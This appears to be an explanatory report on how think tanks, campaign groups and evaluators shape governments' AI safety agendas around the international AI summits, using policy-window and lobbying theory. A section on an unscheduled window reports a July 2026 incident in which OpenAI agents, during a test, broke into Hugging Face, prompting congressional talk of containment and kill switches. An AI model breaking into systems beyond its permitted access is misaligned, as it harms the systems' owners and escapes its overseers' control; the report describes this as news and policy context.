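# How policy organisations influence national AI safety agendas around international summits

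## What are the AI summits, and who tries to shape what governments bring to them?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The summits have no underlying treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host government picks the name, theme and guests, so the meetings differ a good deal. The first concentrated on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and the severe harm it might cause. The fourth was mostly about adopting AI in farming, healthcare and schools.

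Policy organisations are bodies outside government that try to shape public policy through research, advice or campaigning. They have been active around each of these meetings.

| Place and date | Host | Official name | Size | Main written outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | About 150 representatives | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU |
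| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Mostly online | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU; safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | More than 1,000 participants | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI: 61 countries and regional blocs |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | India AI Impact Summit | 300,000 to 600,000 visitors | New Delhi Declaration: 92 countries and international organisations; commitments by 13 companies on usage data and multilingual testing |
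| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Still to come | Still to come |

Some of these figures vary by source or date. The figure of 150 for Bletchley comes from the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), whereas *France’s AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a cap of 100 people. The higher number for New Delhi is the official one, from Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The lower one comes from Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by attendees who thought the event was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Endorsements of the Delhi text grew after the closing day, from the 88 reported in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to the ministry's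 later count of 92.

### Who decides what at a summit

The host government usually appoints one senior person to organise the summit. Switzerland chose Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), her task is to help shape the summit's strategic and scientific direction, bring in high-level participants and build momentum for possible outcomes. Hosts also set the summit's purpose early. Britain published five objectives for Bletchley two months ahead, four of them about the safety of frontier AI.

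Whom to invite is also a policy choice. Britain kept the Bletchley summit small and invited mainly countries with advanced AI industries. France invited participants from more than 100 countries. CSIS thought this made consensus much harder but suited a host that wanted investors to come.

Officials negotiate the declaration in the weeks before the summit, mostly out of public view. European Union documents give the clearest look at this process. In December 2024 the member states authorised the European Commission, the EU's executive, to negotiate the Paris statement. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the Commission took drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and revised the text after their written comments. The Council's *End of Written Procedure*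 (2025) shows that member states finished voting on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

India's timetable looks similar. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) contains a revised draft that EU delegations received on 10 February 2026. The draft matches the published declaration except for small language corrections and the list of endorsers. So an organisation that arrives in the host city with suggested wording is probably too late to influence the declaration, though not too late for everything else.

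Some hosts hold consultations before the summit. Before Bletchley, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK held discussions. Switzerland plans a series of "Road to Geneva" meetings open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

Summits also have side events, which are meetings held around a summit but outside the official negotiations. Paris had about 100 over roughly ten days, some organised by the French government and others independent of it. They are much easier to get into than the leaders' sessions, but it is unclear how much of the discussion in one reaches the other. CSIS describes researchers and civil society in Paris as having almost a separate summit from industry and investors. Participants at the side events actively discussed loss of human control over AI, even as safety almost disappeared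 from the official documents.

### What a declaration can change

The declarations are all non-binding political statements, so no parliament has to ratify them, no court can enforce them, and a government that ignores one risks little beyond embarrassment. EU officials filed the Paris text as a "non-binding instrument". *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, contains the word "voluntary" ten times.

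A statement of this kind can still matter at home, because a minister who has publicly backed an idea has a reason to fund it and officials have a text to cite when colleagues object. The best example is the AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three are technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate models, running them through set tasks to find out, for instance, whether they could help someone mount a cyber attack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help to write standards and work with their counterparts abroad.

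By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something close to one. Araujo and colleagues trace the first three to the British process that led up to Bletchley. Britain had announced the taskforce that became its institute in April 2023, months before governments signed the Bletchley declaration, so the summit seems to have publicised and spread the model more than it created it. Two of the institutes have since changed their names as the politics changed. The British one became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) read both changes as a turn towards national security.

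The other lasting product came from companies. At Seoul sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company undertook:

- to assess the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
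- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- to set out in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not bring back below the line;
- to publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the time of the Paris summit.

The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

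Each company writes its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", which is an obvious weakness. Many signatories published frameworks on time, but the frameworks are not strong. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded those of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders could not always tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Legislation has nevertheless begun to draw on these frameworks, although no law enforced the original promise to publish them.

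### The parts of a national agenda

Policy organisations ultimately aim to shape the national AI safety agenda, which is what a government treats as a problem in AI safety and what it does about it.

1. The stated position. In New Delhi Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI", as Brookings reports.
2. The institute. Japan set one up in February 2024 under its council for science and innovation.
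3. The budget. Canada allotted C$50 million to its institute.
4. The law. The EU has its AI Act, and an AI Office that can regulate the market as well as test models.
5. Diplomacy. Britain used Bletchley to win support for an international scientific report on frontier AI, and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it.

The parts of a national agenda don't change together. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, but kept its institute throughout. The United States rejects global governance but endorsed the Delhi Declaration. Any claim that an organisation "influenced the agenda" therefore needs to specify which part, since a government may give a friendlier speech without committing money or introducing a bill.

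### The organisations and their funders

The organisations fall roughly into six types. The borders are loose, and a few bodies would fit in two.

- General think tanks cover many areas of policy, with AI as one among them. Brookings and CSIS in Washington are examples, as are the Observer Research Foundation and Carnegie India in New Delhi. They live on varying mixes of foundation, corporate, government and private money. Much of their work at summits is convening: the two Indian think tanks brought Indian AI leaders together with African and Asian representatives and with funders at a side event in 2026.
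- Specialist AI governance centres work on little else, usually with philanthropic grants and sometimes inside a university. The Centre for the Governance of AI, The Future Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative belong here. Their output can be very fine-grained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), for example, contains recommendations for future risk-management standards for frontier AI.
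- Campaign groups try to put public pressure on politicians, and depend on donors large and small. The best known are the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI.
- Digital-rights groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights defend privacy, free expression and equal treatment, mainly on foundation grants. The Global Network Initiative works on similar questions but has technology companies among its members.
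- Technical evaluators, among them METR and Apollo Research, test AI models from outside government. They live on donations and, in some cases, on fees for their work. They have expertise that many ministries lack, and some of them also study company policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares developers' policies, including the conditions under which each would halt development.
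- Industry bodies speak for the companies that pay their membership fees. Examples are techUK, India's Nasscom and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

A small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work on extreme risks. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and it has long supported the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants, largely with cryptocurrency donated by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Digital-rights groups draw on a different and older set of donors, including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations.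 The two sets of donors overlap only partly, which is one reason, though probably not the main one, that the two sets of organisations developed separate priorities.

### They want different things

Most of the specialist centres, evaluators and newer campaign groups press governments on extreme risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. Digital-rights groups mostly press on existing harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and false information. Industry bodies want growth and rules their members can accept. General think tanks are harder to categorise. For example, Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India treat the spread of useful AI in poorer countries as a proper summit aim in its own right, rather than something to address after safety.

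These aims needn't exclude each other. At Bletchley, according to the UK government's account, participants disagreed about which risks should come first but noted that work on frontier risks does not rule out work on present ones. But in practice the groups compete for ministers' limited attention and for space in declarations only a few pages long. The number of references to AI safety is one rough measure of who has been getting that space. Singh and colleagues counted 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul one, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's.

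Organisations of the same type also disagree with one another. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it called vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Yet CSIS reports that none of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul presented one in Paris, and that they talked about innovation and showed new products instead.

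## Why might a summit make a government easier to influence?

Policy organisations can lobby a minister at any time, but usually nothing comes of it. The standard explanation of why some moments are better than others comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He wanted to know why officials in Washington suddenly took up subjects they had ignored for years, so between 1976 and 1979 he held 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport in and around the federal government. His book isn't about diplomacy, so applying it to summits takes some care.

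### How subjects reach the agenda

Kingdon used "agenda" to mean the subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time, and "alternatives" to mean the proposals they consider for dealing with a subject. He thought that three processes, which he called streams, run at the same time and mostly independently.

- Problems. Plenty of things are going badly at any time, and officials treat only a few of them as problems for government to fix. A worsening statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can change their minds.
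- Proposals. Specialists in universities, agencies, legislators' offices and think tanks spend years circulating ideas, criticising them and recombining them. The ideas that last tend to be workable and affordable, and to fit the specialists' own values.
- Politics. Elections, new ministers, organised interests and swings in the public mood change what a government is willing to do.

Kingdon found that people often started with a solution they backed and then looked for a problem to attach it to. Officials' attention moves on quickly, so anyone who waits until ministers are interested to start writing a proposal will probably finish too late.

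A policy window is the limited period in which the streams can join. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting in their guide to research using Kingdon's theory. Kingdon called the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, money and reputation to attach a proposal to a problem. Before a window opens, they give talks, publish papers and hold meetings until their idea no longer sounds strange. When it opens, they take the proposal to decision-makers, argue that it answers the problem getting attention at the time, and bargain over changes that will win more support. Kingdon thought persistence probably mattered most, ahead of expertise and connections.

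John Kingdon found that presidents, their appointees and members of Congress did most to decide which subjects reached the agenda, while academics, researchers and career officials had more effect on the policy options considered. If the same is true of AI, a research centre has a better chance of shaping how a safety institute works than of making a prime minister care about safety.

### What a summit adds

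Some policy windows open on a schedule. Kingdon's examples were the annual budget and laws that expire unless Congress renews them. A summit is similar, and four of its features seem to make a government easier to influence.

The first reason is that a summit has a fixed date. A government can normally put off an awkward choice, but it can't easily do so once other leaders have arranged to attend. Policy organisations can also plan backwards from the date, though they need to make their case on the declaration's wording some weeks before the summit.

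Leaders hosting a summit also need something to announce to the press, which favours proposals they can act on quickly. A government can usually create an institute, commission a scientific report or extract a company pledge without passing a law. A licensing system for AI developers would require legislation and probably take years. An organisation with a small, finished proposal therefore has an advantage over one with a large and possibly better proposal.

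Frontier AI was a new subject for most governments in 2023, and a summit team has months at most to write a programme about it. Officials therefore need outside help from people who can explain the technology and draft quickly. Specialist centres can do this, but so can the AI companies, which have far more technical staff.

A summit can also make a government easier to influence by drawing press attention. Journalists who rarely cover AI write about it during a summit and need people to quote, so criticism does a leader more damage than usual. Policy organisations compete for that attention with company announcements and statements by visiting heads of state.

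In Kingdon's terms, press attention helps to define a problem, the shortage of expertise lets in outside proposals, the leader's need for an announcement supplies the politics, and the date forces officials to combine the three. This explanation may be too neat, because a leader who offers to host a summit on AI safety is already interested in the subject, and that interest may explain both the summit and any new policy that follows. Britain, for instance, had its AI taskforce before it announced the Bletchley summit.

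### Attention, decisions and what happens afterwards

It is easy to credit a summit with more than it did, because three different effects tend to go under the single word "influence".

Getting a subject onto the agenda is the easiest kind of influence to see, because it results in speeches and declarations. Getting a decision is much harder. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings report, focuses on why governments never adopt some policies that have reached the agenda. For example, AI was on the US Senate's agenda in 2024, when senior senators in a bipartisan working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing the technology and on safeguards. Congress has done little to follow up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

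Carrying out a decision is a separate task, usually done when public attention is low. Kingdon was explaining attention and choice, so his theory is of little help here. At Seoul, for example, companies publicly promised safety frameworks, but the ones they then wrote were too vague for outsiders to check properly. A later summit can serve as a deadline for promises made at an earlier one, as Paris was meant to do for Seoul. Soder argued beforehand, in *AI Action summit in Paris*, that the meeting should begin by examining whether the earlier commitments had led to real progress. She also warned that without some reward for compliance, the most irresponsible companies would set the standard for the rest.

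Measures with their own staff and budget are the most likely to outlast a summit. The British institute's staff continue their work whatever the institute is called, but nobody is employed to carry out a paragraph in a declaration.

### Hosts and guests

These reasons apply mainly to the host government, which decides what the summit is about and needs it to look like a success. An organisation that persuades the host can therefore affect the agenda of every country attending.

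A guest government has fewer choices to make than the host. It must decide what its delegation will accept in the declaration and whether its minister will bring an announcement. An announcement can matter a good deal. The United States, for example, announced its own safety institute during the Bletchley summit. Organisations that want to influence the declaration must act early and at home. One in Warsaw or Madrid that wanted to change the Paris statement needed to reach a national official the month before, and did not need to travel to Paris. An organisation can also join the delegation. *Public pressure versus lobbying* (Rietig, 2015) describes environmental groups that entered climate talks as advisers to governments, and distinguishes this from lobbying delegates in the venue or protesting.

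A guest government can refuse to sign the summit declaration, as Britain and the United States did in Paris. Refusal gives it some bargaining power over wording, but is a poor way to introduce a subject that the host has left out. Policy organisations are therefore likely to get more from hosts than from guests, and mostly domestic announcements from the latter.

### When the window opens without warning

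Kingdon also described unscheduled windows, such as those that follow a disaster. The United States had one in the summer of 2026. In July, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Members of Congress began citing the break-in almost immediately, often to support proposals they already favoured. A draft bill to make developers disclose the risks of leading models was already circulating when the news came out, according to Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, used it to argue for more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's institute. Two other House members,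 Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, mentioned it when they introduced a bill requiring "kill switches", which would let developers shut a model down quickly. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, asked for new wording on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act, an AI oversight bill already before the House, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

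But the shock alone didn't hold Congress's attention. Dozens of public-interest groups and academics wrote on 31 July to ask for a congressional investigation, and nineteen House members asked on 10 August for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 September, however, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still in recess and that legislators had other work to do.

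On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and that AI companies were not acting responsibly, and his warning spread widely online. Within two days Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into the July break-in. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, which people close to the talks attributed largely to Coxon's resignation. The break-in had given the senators a problem, but Coxon's resignation seven weeks later made it urgent. Kingdon's theory allows for an event to have this effect, though nobody could have used it to predict which event would.

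AI safety groups suddenly gained access to members of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a closed briefing whose announced speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped to investigate the break-in. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he had arranged to see one member of Congress and that about six came, asking how much time was left and what they should do. This is his own account, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. On 30 September the heads of two technical evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, testified before Hawley's subcommittee. Both had worked on testing AI models long before most senators had heard of the subject, roughly as Kingdon would have advised.

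OpenAI had noticed the same window. "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it," wrote Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report. That same day, OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to ask for safety legislation. But an organisation that is visibly prepared for a crisis may be accused of staging one. According to the same report, Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own.

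Congress then passed nothing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus in mid-September and that the president still opposed regulation. Just before the House left for the midterm election campaign, ten members from both parties asked their leaders to take up existing bills immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* adds that the recess began a day early. In the same period, however, California's governor signed two laws, one providing for independent assessment of new frontier models and the other for a register of AI auditors.

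The politics changed in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI safety caucus on 19 November. The caucus plans to seek outside experts, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), so some of September's improvised access may become permanent. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts an "uphill battle" over legislation in the new year, partly because Donald Trump is still president.

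Unlike a summit, the July break-in gave organisations no time to prepare and no say over the subject. Its one advantage for them was that no host could drop safety from the programme. The two kinds of opportunity may also suit different parts of government. A summit puts pressure on ministers and officials, who can announce an institute within weeks. The break-in put pressure mainly on Congress, which needed majorities in both chambers, enough time before an election and a president willing to sign.

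Organisations can sensibly prepare for both in similar ways. After the Paris summit, Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that organisations should draft regulation that was not yet politically possible, so that it would be ready if an AI incident made governments more concerned. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the advice in November and named a few ambitious texts that already existed, including one by the campaign group ControlAI. It also listed half a dozen more modest bills still waiting in Congress, so having drafts ready is clearly not enough without political support.

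### What studies of environmental talks found

Little research exists on AI summits because they are so recent. There is much more on environmental negotiations, because non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have attended them in large numbers since the 1970s. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) criticised earlier writers for mostly taking NGO influence for granted. They proposed a stricter definition, under which an NGO has influence when it intentionally passes information to negotiators and they behave differently as a result, and not merely because it attends, has access or holds many side events.

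In *NGO diplomacy*, Betsill and Corell (2008) gathered studies of five sets of talks and put the same questions to each. The talks were those on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, and the convention on desertification, and the long-running negotiations on forests and whaling. Each study used documents, interviews and observation to set out what the NGOs wanted and did. It then looked for effects on the process, such as how delegates framed the issue or what positions key states took, and on the final text. The researchers traced the steps from the NGOs' actions to these effects and asked what would probably have happened without the NGOs. They rated an NGO's influence as low if it took part without visible effect, moderate if it changed the process, and high if it also changed the agreement.

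NGO influence on the Kyoto Protocol was rated moderate. Environmental groups pushed some governments towards a tougher position but got few of their own demands into the protocol. NGOs had high influence on the desertification convention, which provides for local communities to take part in decisions, as the NGOs had urged.

The book compares the cases on conditions including how early the NGOs acted, how much access the rules gave them, whether they had allies among important states and how much the states had at stake. These two cases differ most obviously in the stakes, because Kyoto threatened to limit fossil fuel use in rich economies, while the desertification convention required much less of them. If AI is similar, safety organisations should find it easier to win a shared scientific report than a limit on what companies may build, and the summits so far are consistent with that.

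In her study of climate talks, Rietig found that advocacy groups had the most influence when they worked with the media to mobilise public pressure, whereas quiet specialists have a large role in Kingdon's account. Both could be right, since public pressure may work better for getting a subject onto the agenda and specialist advice for settling the details. But a research centre would be mistaken to read the environmental literature as proof that quiet advice is enough.

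The comparison with treaty negotiations has limits. Those negotiations last for years, and the same NGOs and diplomats meet repeatedly. Officials write a summit declaration in weeks, and it isn't binding. That should make a declaration easier to influence than a treaty, but also less worth influencing.

### How the idea could be wrong

The main weakness of the theory is that people often identify windows only afterwards. They infer that a window was open if the government adopted a proposal and closed if it didn't, so no outcome could disprove the theory. Even close observers find it hard to tell at the time whether a window is open, as accounts of Congress in September 2026 show. On the 9th, Lehane thought the window was open. On the 15th, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and a Democratic colleague were pressing for a vote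 on their bill. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the elections "essentially shut".

Summits allow a fairer test than shocks, because everyone knows the date in advance and can write down what they expect. The first result is evidence against the simple idea that a summit makes a government easier to influence. Paris had a fixed date, a president with investments to announce and heavy press coverage, yet safety became less prominent because the host preferred another theme. Whittlestone uses the change from Bletchley to Paris as her main example of how political interest in safety rises and falls. A summit on a different theme may even be worse for a subject than no summit, since officials can cite its programme when they decline a meeting. Soder saw a related risk that a broader agenda would make it harder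 to get binding commitments from the few companies responsible for the highest risks.

Several findings would count against the claim that summits make governments easier to influence:

- Governments adopt safety measures about as often in ordinary months as in the months around a summit.
- Host governments do no more than similar governments that have never hosted.
- Officials mostly adopt proposals that somebody wrote after attention arrived, which would undercut the advice to prepare early.
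- Organisations with a finished proposal do no better than those with only a general concern.

The evidence so far is mixed. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan set one up about three months later, which supports the claim. But the EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law to date, began as a European Commission proposal in 2021, two years before the first summit, and went through the EU's ordinary procedure. Four summits with different hosts and themes are far too few for a statistical comparison. For now, most of the evidence has to come from tracing individual decisions through drafts, meetings and interviews, much as Betsill and Corell's contributors did for Kyoto.

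## How does a policy organisation change what a government does?

Governments tend to have plenty of advice on AI, but ministers and legislators are often short of time, technical staff and arguments that will satisfy a sceptical colleague. A policy organisation usually gets their attention by helping with one of these. It can write the text of a proposal, lend people, do technical work, answer consultations, hold side events, brief legislators and rally the public behind them, or remind a government of a promise it made at an earlier summit. Most organisations combine several of these methods.

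### Writing proposals and draft text

A British backbencher has a few staff, who are mostly busy with constituents' problems, and no legal drafters. An organisation that provides a usable amendment, or a whole bill, saves the member weeks of work. In return, it gets to influence the definitions and powers in the text, which determine whom the law would affect.

A policy organisation can draft legislation itself, though good drafting is expensive. ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at almost all mental work. It wrote a British bill with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Most text of this kind fails because nobody with the power to adopt it wants it. A sponsor may also change it substantially, and opponents may attack the sponsor for letting outsiders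 write it.

The best-known explanation of why legislators take this help is *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff of the University of Michigan. Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if they were mainly trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly give these allies information, political intelligence and labour to help them get further with aims they already had.

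The model is a budget problem. Suppose a legislator cares about AI and housing, and the office has H hours to divide between them. If a unit of progress costs *a* hours on AI and *h* hours on housing, the office can afford any combination that satisfies

*a* × (progress on AI) + *h* × (progress on housing) = H

Hall and Deardorff's lobbyist lowers *a* rather than trying to change how much the legislator values AI compared with housing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amendment takes her office 50 hours and an organisation offers to do 30 of them. If she has 100 hours, she now has time for five amendments instead of two, or for two amendments with 60 hours left over for housing. She still has to put in 20 hours on each, which is why Hall and Deardorff compare the help to a matching grant. An opponent of AI regulation wouldn't put in those hours, so the offer is no use to him.

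Hall and Deardorff predicted that organisations would concentrate on their allies, and would affect how hard those allies work more than how anyone votes. They accepted that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but thought the conditions for this were relatively uncommon.

A House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 fits this account. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He began by thanking ControlAI for "the support it is giving me", according to the record republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). The subsidy seems to have helped a sympathetic peer press the government, but it could not make the government agree with him.

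### Lending people

In a secondment or fellowship, someone outside government pays all or part of the cost of a specialist who works inside it for a year or two. The ministry or legislator gets scarce expertise cheaply. The organisation loses a good employee for that time and can't direct their work, but the employee learns how officials make decisions and may persuade colleagues in government to take the subject seriously.

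Britain drew on several outsiders this way in 2023. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits. Private fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon place technology specialists in congressional offices.

Placing specialists in government can fail unnoticed when the host office gives them nothing important to do. It can also draw public criticism. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon, with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics thought this would shift Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. Fellows answer to the office rather than the funder, which weakens the objection somewhat, but the funder still affects which concerns officials hear about by choosing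 which specialists to pay for.

Governments can also recruit experts themselves. Hunt noted in the January debate that, two days earlier, the technology department had announced a scheme to bring British AI experts into Whitehall. Such schemes reduce officials' dependence on staff lent by outside organisations, though some recruits will come from those same organisations.

### Doing technical work that a ministry can't

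Technical evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can test a frontier model for a ministry, or assess a company's claim that its model is safe. This gives officials findings that they could not have produced themselves and can defend to colleagues. The evaluators must pay for computing and for staff whom AI companies also want to hire, and they often depend on those same companies for access to the models.

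Evaluators' findings go out of date quickly. An official can also accept a finding without accepting the policy the evaluator thinks should follow from it.

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, explained how experts can nonetheless change what a government wants, in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community, in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share:

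- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for deciding whether a claim is sound;
- a common policy project.

Haas would call a campaign group an interest group if its members share values and a project but not beliefs about causes or standards of evidence.

Influence begins when a government faces a problem it understands too poorly to know its own interest, and officials ask specialists to explain it. The explanation shapes what the officials think their country should want. Some specialists then take government posts or permanent advisory roles, so their view can survive a change of minister. When members of the community in several countries give similar advice, the governments' positions move closer together. Haas had seen this in his earlier research on pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments backed stronger controls once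 marine scientists and their allies had established themselves in the administration.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied the theory to AI researchers and campaigners. He took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts understand decision-makers and have access to them; respected data exists and the experts' aims fit existing institutions; they act early or in a technical phase of policymaking; and they are credible and more united than their rivals. Belfield thought the AI community broadly met all five. He expected its influence to shrink, though not vanish, as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became more political.

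His main example, the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, shows the limits of expert agreement. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about the weapons in 2015, and members of the community lobbied diplomats. They helped put the weapons firmly on the international agenda but had not won a ban. For frontier AI, unity is probably now the hardest condition to meet. Researchers agree fairly widely that somebody independent should test advanced models, but they agree much less on whether AI could cause human extinction or what governments should do about it.

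### What outside reviewers get from the International AI Safety Report

The group around the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley, is the closest thing to an epistemic community that the summits have produced. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Mozilla Foundation, RAND and Good Ancestors Policy, a small Australian group.

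Specialists in each subject read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the organisations, a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, and a group of senior academic advisers. At this stage, a reviewer can correct an error or point out a missing study before the document reaches ministers at the next summit. A reviewing organisation also learns what evidence governments are about to rely on, and it can mention its role as a reviewer when it next asks an official for a meeting.

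However, reviewers had no veto, because the writers kept full discretion over the content and took up comments "where appropriate". The writers also made no policy recommendations, so an organisation could not use the review to win endorsement for a law it favoured. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed the draft.

Choices about the report's scope affected it more than most comments could. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, he and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. A digital-rights group commenting on the draft could still improve the pages on manipulation, but it was unlikely to bring back a chapter on discrimination.

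An organisation's staff have far more say as writers than as reviewers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research each had an employee in the writing group. The acknowledgements do not record which comments the writers accepted, so being listed as a reviewer is evidence of little more than access.

### Answering consultations and holding side events

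Of these routes, answering a government consultation in writing takes the least staff time, perhaps a few days. Officials get evidence and early warning of practical problems, and can tell critics that they consulted. But a response may be one of thousands. The White House received more than 10,000 comments when it invited views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. Officials may also have settled the main question before they consult. France consulted widely before the Paris summit, but safety still became a lower priority in the programme.

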